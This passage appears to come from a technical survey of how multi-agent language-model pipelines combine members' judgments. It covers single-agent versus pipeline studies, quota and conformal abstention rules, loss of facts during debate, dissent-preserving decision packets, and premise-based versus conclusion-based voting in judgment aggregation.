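Some of the failures would matter in any pipeline. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so a deciding agent's choice may depend on which report comes first. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, but Baig and colleagues found no consistent improvement in the other models whose reasoning setting they varied.

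Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. This implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Members of a pipeline usually answer the same question, but this result is less worrying than it looks. The researchers had instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw the same instructions but still gave this a lot of weight, as an aggregator normally should.

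The human labels are uncertain too. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Both the researchers and Fable 5 may have lacked the time or resources to judge the proposals carefully.

Models can do much better when they are able to test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation for its experiments as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same score. The two tests measure different skills, but the contrast suggests that a deciding agent should be able to check claims as well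 as read them. In the release review, access to a test database may help more than a longer report from each agent.

### Whether one agent could do all the work

If a deciding agent can judge and improve on the members' reports, it might do just as well without them. Many experiments can't settle this because their pipelines use far more computation than the single agent they are compared with. For example, Maryanskyy and colleagues compared their mixed teams with one call to Claude Opus.

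*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with several kinds of pipeline, all given the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while it reasons. It tests four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and for two pipelines that end with a deciding agent.

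| Thinking tokens | One agent | Two agents debate, a third writes the answer | Agents answer separately, a judge selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Splitting a small token budget between several agents clearly hurts performance, since none of them has enough tokens to reason well. With 10,000 tokens, the gap between one agent and several almost disappears. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, even did slightly better with a judge on one test set (71.9% against 69.2%) and with debate on the other (45.8% against 42.8%). These differences were within the margin of error.

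Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and m the messages that members write on the basis of C. Let I(Y; C) be the information that C contains about Y. Processing cannot add information about Y, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; m).

The lowest possible error rate is at least as low with C as with m. An agent that has C can always match the pipeline by writing the same messages the members would have written and applying the same decision rule to them. It may also do better by using details that the messages leave out.

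The proof assumes an ideal reader of C, but a real model may overlook a sentence in a long document or lack a fact that another model learned in training. The argument also doesn't apply when members have information that the single agent lacks, such as a private database or the results of tests only they can run.

Tran and Kiela tested how agents handle hard-to-read material by replacing random tokens with others. A single Qwen3-30B agent did better than a pipeline of agents working one after another when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the pipeline was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it.

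Their analysis of individual questions also shows that a final step can lose a correct answer. With 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but incorrectly as a pipeline. In 23 of these, the pipeline's reasoning contained the correct answer, but its final answer left it out. On another 72 questions, the pipeline was right and the single agent was wrong. In nine of those, the single agent had the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

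Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, explain when short messages between agents help and when they hurt. Suppose one agent has gathered a context C and passes a summary m to the next, which has a subtask X with the correct result Y. The summary loses

Δ = I(C; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X),

which is the information about Y that the next agent could have found in C but can't find in m. In their model, the gain from using the summary instead of the full context is

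G = H(C | m) − β × Δ.

H(C | m) is the amount of information in C that the summary leaves out. It counts as a benefit because leaving information out spares the next agent from reading clutter. The weight β is higher for more capable models because they cope well with clutter, so they gain relatively little from a summary and lose more when it omits something useful. If the summary could be any length, the first agent could pass on all of C, and the pipeline could do whatever a single agent does.

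Yu and colleagues sorted tasks by how much detail the next agent would need, rather than measuring these quantities directly. They then compared a pipeline that passed on summaries with a single agent that followed the same plan but kept the full context. The table gives the pipeline's lead over the single agent in percentage points.

| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
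|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | The location of an object | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Product details and browsing history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Trips with strict constraints (TravelPlanner) | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | Exact results of earlier commands | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

Most of the table fits the theory. Summaries help with household tasks, where one location is enough, but make the strongest model much worse at planning trips, where one hotel choice can put the whole trip over budget. The office tasks fit less well, since the medium model lost more than the strongest one. The comparison also favors the pipeline, because following a fixed plan can make a single agent worse. A single agent running on Qwen3.5-27B that planned for itself completed 90.3% of the household tasks, compared with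 89.5% for the pipeline.

These studies weaken the case for dividing a question among copies of one model when a single copy could read everything and think for longer. Separate members are easier to justify when they have different knowledge or tools, or when there is too much material for one agent to read well. In those cases, a deciding agent also has the most information to draw on.

The members' reports are summaries in the sense of Yu and colleagues, so they limit what a deciding agent can do. If B reports only "incompatible data", the deciding agent doesn't see the error message and has little more information than a vote count would give it. A designer can ask for full reports with the evidence attached, but then the deciding agent must read the kind of long logs that Qwen3-32B handled poorly. The designer can also have members send short reports and let the deciding agent request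 the evidence behind any claim that would change its answer.

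## The case for not forcing a single answer

A deciding agent that requests more evidence still has to choose an answer once no more is available. An aggregator could instead leave the question open. In the release review, it could pass B's and C's objections to an engineer, who would have two specific claims to check before anyone decides.

### Quotas that leave questions open

Under a quota rule, the group accepts a statement only if a set number of members accept it. Let k be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set among the statements. List explains that the group never contradicts itself if the quota is above (k − 1)/k of the members. This is because, for each statement the group accepts, fewer than 1/k of the members do not accept it. For any k accepted statements, these members add up to less than the whole group, so at least one member accepts all k. If the k statements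 contradicted each other, that member's judgments would be inconsistent, which the theory rules out.

In the release review, the largest such set is {p, q, ¬r}, so k is 3 and the quota must exceed two thirds. With three agents, that requires unanimity, which leaves p, q and r all open.

In a group of nine, seven votes are enough. But seven agents could accept p and seven could accept q while only five accept both. The group would then accept both premises but reach no verdict on r, although r follows from them. List adds that small minorities can block any judgment, so groups with high quotas risk a stalemate.

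Different statements can have different quotas. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, give the exact condition for consistency. Let n be the number of members, m(φ) the number of votes that statement φ needs, and |Z| the number of statements in a set Z. The group's judgments are always consistent if and only if, for every minimally inconsistent set Z,

Σ m(φ) > n × (|Z| − 1), summed over the statements φ in Z.

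A team can use this to make approval harder than refusal. Suppose p, q and r each need three votes and their negations each need two. For {p, q, ¬r}, the quotas add up to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is more than 3 × 2 = 6, and all the smaller sets meet the same condition. The pipeline then releases a change if all three agents call it safe, blocks it if two or more call it unsafe, and asks a person if exactly one calls it unsafe. With A, B and C, it blocks the release and lists both p and q as undecided.

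### Acting only when one answer remains

Quotas ignore how sure each agent is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use stated probabilities to decide when a pipeline should act and when it should ask a person. Their method, conformal social choice, has four steps:

1. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds. In each round, every agent gives a probability for every option.
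2. Software averages these probabilities, which gives each option y a pooled probability P(y).
3. The software calibrates a cut-off on n past questions with known answers. Each past question gets the score 1 − P(correct answer), which is high if the agents gave the correct answer little chance. If the team tolerates a miss rate of α, the cut-off c is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.
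4. For a new question, the software keeps every option with a pooled probability of at least 1 − c. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person receives the shortlist, and if none do, a person reviews the whole question.

For example, with 99 past questions and an α of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.90, an option needs a pooled probability of at least 0.10 to remain. Pooled probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 leave two options, so the question goes to a person. Probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 leave only one, so the system acts.

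The method guarantees that the options it keeps include the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, as long as the new question comes from the same mix as the past ones, a condition called exchangeability. The new question's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 lowest. The agents' probabilities don't have to be accurate, but a team that starts reviewing a different kind of software would have to recalibrate.

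The guarantee is an average over all questions, so fewer than 95% of the answers the system acts on may be right. It also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that ends the debate as soon as one option remains.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 questions with up to ten options each, drawn from eight subjects. The debates ended in a unanimous wrong answer 586 times and a unanimous right answer 3,434 times. The table shows how many of these answers the method would have sent to a person after the last round, with an α of 5%.

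| Subject | Unanimous wrong answers sent to a person | Unanimous right answers sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

About 4% of the unanimous answers that got through were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers. But people would have had to review roughly two right answers for every wrong one.

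In law, the method barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The agents had given some correct answers almost no chance, so the calibrated cut-off kept every option with a pooled probability of at least 0.3%, usually about seven of the ten. When Wang and colleagues let the system stop as soon as one option was left, it still referred 93.8% of the law questions to a person. Raising α to 10% reduced this to 79.1%.

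A much simpler rule, acting only when the top option had a pooled probability of at least 95%, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and sent 26.8% of the right ones to a person. The conformal method adds the guarantee and the shortlist. On a yes-or-no question such as r, however, a shortlist of both answers gives the reviewer no information, so the method adds only the guarantee.

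### What discussion removes

By the time a debated case reaches a person, the agents may have stopped mentioning the facts that matter. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 710 moral dilemmas from an online forum and 1,044 issues in the news. GPT-5 split each case into short facts and marked those whose omission could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the agents then talked for three rounds.

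With GPT-4.1, 54% to 73% of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's response by the last round, depending on the type of case and on who could read whose messages. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 38%. Shorter responses explain some, but not most, of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents went through three rounds on the news issues without reading one another's responses, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in full discussion. The agents' positions also converged, and the final majority usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly.

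Wan and colleagues then had agents discuss dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and the agents got 19.2% of them wrong. Discussion may not have caused every error, because the sample included only cases the model had already got right, so a second attempt could not have raised the score.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions distinct but preserved few facts. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 40% of the critical facts on news issues, while a team of three GPT versions lost 64%. This is weak evidence for mixing models, because Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 each lost less than 40% on their own. A safer remedy is to store every agent's first report before discussion and give those reports to the reviewer.

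### Warnings that lose the vote

An agent may detect that the evidence is mixed without affecting the result. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied fact-checking panels whose judges could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear tight-fitting masks for a long time. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

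The panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini decided by majority vote. It gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of 150 claims that human annotators had labelled as conflicting. All three judges voted on 27 of those 28 claims. They all chose the same side on 14, and on the other 13 (48%), two judges outvoted a third that did not pick a side.

Xu also tried a rule that returns "conflicting" if any judge does. With it, the panel recognised 89.3% of the conflicting claims, up from 77.3% with majority voting. But accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell from 78% to 67%, because one mistaken "conflicting" vote was now enough to block a correct verdict. A confidence threshold can't easily replace these votes, because the panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly took a side and 93% when it correctly took one.

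Newer models made the same error when they judged alone. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on about 30% of the conflicting claims, despite instructions not to and three worked examples. Xu then asked each model, in a new conversation, only whether the evidence pointed both ways. In about two thirds of the cases where they had taken a side, the models recognised the conflict and quoted evidence for both sides. A pipeline may therefore detect more conflicts by asking about the evidence separately than by adding "conflicting" to the list of answers. All these rates depend on the annotators' labels, and nobody has independently checked how reliable the "conflicting" label is.

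Models can also abstain too readily. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an option can make models decline questions they can answer, and that their accuracy recovers when the option is removed. A designer who treats abstention as a sign of doubt should first test the models on questions with known answers.

### Decisions with the dissent attached

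A pipeline can preserve disagreement and still reach a decision. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system called Deliberative Collective Intelligence, in which four agents with different roles propose, challenge and score options. If they do not converge in the rounds allowed, as happened in 51% of sessions, a fixed series of tie-breaking rules picks the winner. Each session ends with a "decision packet" containing the chosen option, the next steps, unresolved objections, a minority report with the dissenters' reasons and confidence, and the conditions for reopening the decision.

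For the release review, the packet might contain a decision to block the change, A's view that the tests and the data are in order, and a recommendation to reopen the question if the change runs without errors on a copy of the stored data. Someone who later runs that test will know which decision it affects.

Prakash tested the system on 45 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another Gemini model scored the results out of 10. Minority reports came out of 98% of the sessions. The system averaged 8.24, compared with 7.75 for an unstructured debate and 8.84 for a single agent, which used about 1/62 as many tokens. The system beat the single agent only on five tasks that required combining information from different perspectives (9.56 to 9.25). It did much worse on routine decisions (5.39 to 7.88).

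The minority reports show that agents will fill in a required section, but not that the process uncovers more problems, since the single agent named an average of 10.5 risks per task and the deliberating agents named 4.3. Prakash did not test whether the packets helped people make better decisions. For many tasks, attaching the members' original reports to the answer may provide most of the benefit with far fewer resources.

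Preserving disagreement matters most on questions of value, where there may be no correct answer for agents to converge on. In *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026), seven agents each ranked three policy options from an assigned perspective, such as security, simplicity or performance. Sela measured how far their first choices clustered on one option, with 100% meaning all seven agreed. Replacing seven copies of one small model with seven different small models reduced this clustering from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. On housing, public housing won in 23 of 25 runs with the copies, while the mixed group was divided mainly between public housing and rent control.

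Some of this difference may come from the choice of models. All the copies were Mistral-7B, whereas Sela had matched each model in the mixed group to the perspective it expressed best. Models may also differ for reasons unrelated to values.

Sela then had Claude Sonnet 4 score how well each agent's reasoning reflected its perspective, and gave agents with higher scores more weight. This made the child welfare results more diverse. It made the housing results slightly less diverse, because the two highest-scoring perspectives both favoured deregulation. The weights changed the winning housing policy in 19 of 35 runs. Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted results, so readers can see when the outcome depends on a judgment of quality.

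The pattern of disagreement can also help decide what happens next. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorts cases by whether agents agree in their reasoning and whether they agree in their decisions, then uses the result to choose whether to decide, gather more information or ask a person. In a test on content moderation, conflict between people's values showed up most strongly where agents reasoned alike but decided differently. B and C, by contrast, reach the same decision for different reasons. More information would help in their case because a test can settle each of their claims.

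*When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a system for analysing public comments that shows the reviewer each model's label beside the model's name, instead of combining the labels, so the reviewer can see where the models disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) also uses disagreement between agents to predict where human review of moderation decisions may help, but cautions against assuming that it matches disagreement between people.

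### Who gets the open cases

The main objection to all these methods is that the question still needs an answer, so abstaining only moves the work and the power to someone else. A person who receives 94% of the law questions is doing the job the pipeline was supposed to do. If reviewers are too busy to examine each case, they may approve the first option on the shortlist, and the decision is then no better than a forced one.

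Leaving a question open also has consequences. "No verdict" blocks a software release if nothing happens until a person decides, but allows it if the software goes live after a day without objections. Whoever sets that default decides the outcome of every case that nobody reaches in time, and the number of those cases is controlled by whoever sets the quota or α.

An institution can create doubt on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves that an institution can lower a model's confidence on chosen cases without making the model less accurate on others. A bank could do this to applicants from one district and present the resulting delays as caution. The proposed defence checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time on those applicants but reports only 60% confidence, the doubt is not genuine.

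Supporters of abstention can answer that forcing an answer also gives someone power, such as the person who wrote the tie-break or chose the order of the questions, usually out of users' sight. When a case is referred, the disagreement is at least visible and a named person settles it. That person can also gather new evidence, for example by running B's test again, which counting the reports can't do. This reply weakens as referrals increase. An engineer can check two claims about one release in an afternoon, but can't keep up with hundreds of such cases a day.

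## Whether voting on reasons or on answers is right more often

A pipeline that handles hundreds of cases a day has to settle most of them without a person, so it matters which voting method is right more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared voting on reasons (the premise-based procedure) with voting on answers (the conclusion-based procedure), using the same kind of probability model as Condorcet's theorem. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, revised in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, extended their results and calculated how often the two procedures disagree.

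### Three members and two premises

In *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of their paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz use the example of a dean who asks professors whether a colleague deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. The release review has the same structure. The model makes four assumptions:

- The number of members is odd.
- Each member judges each premise correctly with the same probability a, which is above one half.
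- Whether a member is right about one premise has no bearing on the other premise or on the other members.
- Each member accepts r exactly when it accepts both p and q.

For three members, let m(x) be the probability that at least two say yes when each says yes with probability x:

m(x) = 3x²(1 − x) + x³.

If a is 0.7, a majority judges any one premise correctly with probability m(0.7) = 0.784. The premise-based procedure approves a change if a majority accepts p and a majority accepts q, so its chance of approval is the product of the chances of those two majorities. For the conclusion-based procedure, the chance of approval is m applied to the chance that a single member accepts both premises.

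| What is true | Premise-based: chance of approval | Conclusion-based: chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises hold | 0.784 × 0.784 = 0.615 | m(0.7 × 0.7) = m(0.49) = 0.485 |
| Exactly one holds | 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169 | m(0.7 × 0.3) = m(0.21) = 0.114 |
| Neither holds | 0.216 × 0.216 = 0.047 | m(0.3 × 0.3) = m(0.09) = 0.023 |

Approval is correct only if both premises hold, which gives the following accuracy.

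| What is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises hold | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Exactly one holds | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither holds | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Average, if each premise holds half the time | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The middle row counts twice in the average, because either premise may be the one that holds.

The two averages are almost equal because, when the procedures disagree, each is right about half the time. With three members, they disagree only when one member accepts both premises, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, as A, B and C do in the running example. Each premise then has two votes for it and one against. One yes and one no cancel out, leaving as much evidence as a single yes vote, so there is a 70% probability that the tests cover the change and a 70% probability that the data are compatible. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or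 49%, so on these assumptions blocking the release is right 51% of the time.

The same result follows from the algebra. The premise-based procedure's average accuracy minus the conclusion-based procedure's is

1.5 × a²(1 − a)² × (2a² − 1),

which is positive only if a is above √0.5, or about 70.7%. An accuracy of 70% falls just short.

The answer also depends on how often the premises hold. If each holds with probability h, independently of the other, the premise-based procedure is more accurate in a panel of three when

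h/(1 − h) × a/(1 − a) > 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

Suppose 80% of changes have good tests and 80% have compatible data. The change that A, B and C reviewed then has an 82% chance of being safe. Over all changes, the premise-based procedure is right 69.7% of the time and the conclusion-based one 63.3%. Approving every change without review would be right 64% of the time, slightly more often than the conclusion-based procedure.

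These results match the general pattern that Bovens and Rabinowicz found. Voting on the premises usually does better, but voting on the conclusion can do better when the group is small, its members are not very accurate and the premises are seldom true.

### Larger groups and longer checklists

The near-tie disappears as the panel grows. In the next table, members are still assumed to be right 70% of the time, and each premise is true half the time.

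| Members | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| 11 | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 85.5% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 75% |

As the panel grows, majorities on the separate premises become more reliable, as in Condorcet's theorem. But even when a change is safe, a single member accepts both premises only 49% of the time. In a very large panel, slightly more than half of the members therefore reject the safe change, and the vote on r blocks it. The panel ends up blocking every change, which is right in the three cases out of four where the change has a fault. The decline is slow because 49% is close to half.

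Members need to be more accurate when there are more premises. List shows that with k premises, a vote on the conclusion is reliable in large groups only if members' chance of judging each premise correctly is above the k-th root of 0.5, which is 79% for three premises and 93% for ten.

Long checklists cause trouble in small panels too. Suppose three agents check a change against ten requirements, and each agent is right about each requirement 90% of the time. If the change meets all ten, the premise-based procedure approves it 75% of the time, but a vote on the verdict approves it only 28% of the time, because most agents wrongly see at least one fault. However, the premise-based procedure also approves a change with exactly one fault 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a vote on the verdict.

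How finely a group divides a question can change the answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz give the example of a conclusion that requires both "A or B" and "C or D". Because members favour different alternatives, majorities may reject each of A, B, C and D but accept "A or B" and "C or D". The premise-based procedure then rejects the conclusion if the group votes on the four simple statements and accepts it if the group votes on the two compound ones.

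### Which mistakes each procedure makes

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between blocking a safe change and approving a faulty one, which matters for safety. With three members who are right 70% of the time, voting on the premises wrongly blocks 38.5% of safe changes, compared with 51.5% for voting on the verdict. But voting on the premises also wrongly approves 16.9% of changes with one fault, compared with 11.4% for voting on the verdict.

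The direction of this difference does not depend on the numbers. A majority that accepts r also accepts p and q, so a vote on the premises approves every change that a vote on the verdict would approve, but it can also approve changes that a vote on the verdict would reject. In large panels of competent members, wrongful approvals become rare under both procedures, so the extra risk mainly affects small panels.

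Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, give wrongful approvals a weight w and wrongful rejections a weight 1 − w. They measure wrongful approvals in the hardest case, where exactly one premise is false. With three members, the premise-based procedure is better as long as w is below the members' accuracy. If members are 70% accurate, it is better unless a wrongful approval counts more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as a wrongful rejection. In larger panels, it can be better even at somewhat higher weights.

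Alabert and Farré find that, at equal weights, the premise-based procedure is better for every panel size and every accuracy above one half. This does not contradict the 80.7% and 80.9% above, which are for a different mix of changes. Equal weights mean that safe and unsafe changes are equally common and that every unsafe change has a single fault. On that mix, the three-member panel is right 72.3% of the time if it votes on the premises and 68.6% if it votes on the verdict.

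They also propose a compromise called the path-by-path rule. The group approves if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject p and outnumber those who reject q. With three or five members, the rule gives the same results as a vote on the verdict. With seven, the results can differ. If three members accept both premises, two accept only p and two accept only q, the rule approves the change although four of the seven consider it unsafe.

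A team can also decide the disputed case directly by weighing how bad each mistake would be. If the change reviewed by A, B and C has a 49%, or even an 82%, chance of being safe, a team that considers an unsafe release ten times as bad as a needless delay should block it.

The asymmetry reverses when either premise alone is enough for the conclusion. Suppose, for example, that a change needs a security review if it affects passwords or payments. The premise-based procedure then misses more of the changes that need a review than voting on the answer does, but it leads to fewer unnecessary reviews.

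### Being right for the right reasons

A group can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. If the data are incompatible but a majority blames the tests instead, the group is right to block the release but sends the engineers to repair something that works.

If a verdict counts as right only when it rests on correct judgments of both premises, the premise-based procedure is right with probability 0.784², or 61.5%, whichever premises are true. The conclusion-based procedure gives no official reasons for its verdict, so Bovens and Rabinowicz ask how often the same majority of members judges both premises correctly. With three members, the probability is m(0.49), or 48.5%.

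The premise-based procedure never does worse by this standard. If the same majority is right about both premises, then a majority is right about p and a majority is right about q. But the majorities for p and q can consist of different members, and then only the premise-based procedure succeeds.

When exactly one premise is false, the premise-based procedure blocks the change 83.1% of the time but identifies the fault correctly only 61.5% of the time, so about a quarter of its correct refusals come with a wrong diagnosis. These errors matter a great deal if another agent will repair whatever the panel reports, but may not matter for an automatic gate that only has to stop bad releases.

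Supporters of voting on answers can reply with an argument that Bovens and Rabinowicz credit to Peter Pagin. Some philosophers define knowledge as true belief reached by a reliable method. By that definition, wherever voting on answers is more reliable than voting on reasons, a group that votes on answers has a better claim to know the answer, even if its members cannot agree on why it is right.

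Members may also base their verdicts on considerations that the team never approved, such as an agent's dislike of the coding style. This cannot happen in the model, because every member derives r from p and q. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask whether voting on the premises gains accuracy when members cannot be trusted to apply the agreed criteria, but they leave the question open.

### Rules between the two procedures

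A group does not have to ignore either the premises or the conclusion. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, studied a family of distance-based rules, which choose the consistent set of answers closest to the members' reports. Each premise has a weight of 1 in the distance, and the conclusion has a weight t. For a conclusion that requires all the premises, the group accepts it if every premise i satisfies

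(2vᵢ − n) + t × (2vᵣ − n) > 0,

where n is the number of members, vᵢ the number who accept premise i and vᵣ the number who accept the conclusion. Each bracket is a margin, the votes for a statement minus the votes against it.

With t = 0, the rule counts only the premises, so it is the premise-based procedure. With t = 1, the rule treats all the answers alike and is the one Pigozzi applied to the dilemma. As t grows without limit, the rule becomes the conclusion-based procedure.

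In the release review, each premise has a margin of +1 and the verdict has a margin of −1, so the left side is 1 − t. The group approves if t is below 1 and blocks if t is above 1. If t is exactly 1, there is a tie, which Hartmann and colleagues resolve by rejecting the conclusion. With three members and two premises, the procedures can disagree only in this way, so every rule in the family behaves like one of the two extremes.

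Larger groups make a real compromise possible. In an example from Hartmann and colleagues, seven members of a city council vote on a new harbour. Three accept both premises, two accept only the first and two accept only the second. Each premise has a margin of +3 and the conclusion has a margin of −1, so the council builds the harbour if t is below 3.

In very large groups, the rule recognises a true conclusion only if the members' accuracy is above

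(√(2t² + 2t + 1) − 1) / (2t).

This threshold approaches 50% as t goes to 0, is about 61.8% at t = 1 and approaches 70.7% as t grows. For members who are right 70% of the time, a vote on the verdict alone fails in the limit, but any t below 20 is enough to avoid this, so the premises need only a small share of the weight.

Hartmann and colleagues also calculated results for groups of up to about 40. More weight on the conclusion helped when groups were small and members were barely better than chance, because such groups often reached majorities for both premises by luck. Otherwise a low t usually did as well or better. In one example, 11 members were right 70% of the time and each premise was true 70% of the time. A low t still did as well or better there even when the loss from a wrongful approval, compared with a correct decision, was twice the loss from a wrongful rejection.

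They compared these rules with an outside decision-maker who knows how accurate the members are and how often the premises hold, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of the conclusion. No rule can do better on average than this decision-maker, but with 11 members and premises that hold 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure came very close.

A deciding agent could make the same calculation, but it would have to estimate the members' accuracy. Overestimating their accuracy did little harm, because the decision-maker then followed the majority on each premise. Underestimating it led to much worse decisions.

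### How often the procedures disagree

All of these comparisons concern cases in which the procedures give different answers. If dilemmas are rare, the choice hardly affects average accuracy.

Each member can accept both premises, only p, only q or neither, so three members can submit 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of reports. A dilemma occurs when one member accepts both premises, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, which can happen in six ways. If all four kinds of report are equally likely, a dilemma occurs 6 times in 64, or 9.4% of the time. List calculates that this rises to 21.6% for 11 members and approaches 25% as the group grows.

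Members who are right 70% of the time produce fewer dilemmas. The rate is 13.0% when both premises hold, 5.6% when one does and 2.4% when neither does, which averages 6.6% if each premise holds half the time. Under these conditions, choosing the better procedure can therefore raise a three-member panel's average accuracy by at most 6.6 percentage points.

Other mixes of reports give very different figures. If each member has a 33% chance of accepting both premises, a 33% chance of accepting only p and a 33% chance of accepting only q, a dilemma occurs 21.6% of the time with three members and 91.0% of the time with 31. In large groups, a small change in the mix can determine whether a dilemma is likely. If 26% of members accept both premises, 24% reject both and the rest are split evenly between accepting only p and only q, the frequency of dilemmas tends to 100% as the group grows. If the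 26% and 24% are swapped, it tends to zero.

Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2012), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, report a much lower figure, but for a different process in which agents adjust whole sets of beliefs by averaging them with those of like-minded agents. Each agent has less than a 2% chance of becoming inconsistent.

There is little evidence from real votes. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. List cites a study of three related environmental proposals on the 1990 California ballot, in which fewer than 6% of the sampled voters supported the exact combination that won. If voters had also voted on that combination as a whole, it would presumably have failed.

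Courts provide better records because judges publish their reasons. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports that Matthew Hitt searched the US Supreme Court's decisions from 1946 to 2010 and found 146 dilemmas, a little over two a year. In every known case, lawyers have treated the outcome that most justices supported as the Court's decision, so the Court in effect uses the conclusion-based procedure.

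That settles who wins the case but can leave later courts without clear guidance. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), five justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, DC, sue people from other states in federal court, but disagreed on why. Some later courts followed the votes on the separate issues, and others followed the outcome.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also examines 14 dilemmas in which a majority agreed on one reason but disagreed about the grounds for it. Later judges cited the shared reason slightly more favourably than the grounds that only a minority had accepted. These records show how people handle a dilemma, but not which procedure is more accurate, because there is no independent way to check whether the Court's decisions were correct.

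### When judgments are not independent

Language models often make the same mistakes, so the two procedures give different answers less often than they would if the models erred independently. Suppose three agents reason alike and submit identical reports 47% of the time, and judge independently the rest of the time. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.47, the value Liu measured between models from different developers. Identical reports never produce a dilemma, so dilemmas fall from 6.6% of cases to 3.5%. The premise-based procedure is right 77.8% of the time and the conclusion-based one 77.9%, compared with 74.5% for a single agent.

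Adding members no longer makes the group certain to be right. In this example, accuracy levels off at 88.0% when members vote on the premises and at 74.8% when they vote on the verdict, so voting on the premises keeps a smaller advantage in large groups.

Rare dilemmas are therefore not always a good sign. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) found in simulations that correlated advisers show less visible disagreement than independent ones. A user who sees them agree cannot tell whether they reached the answer independently or made the same error.

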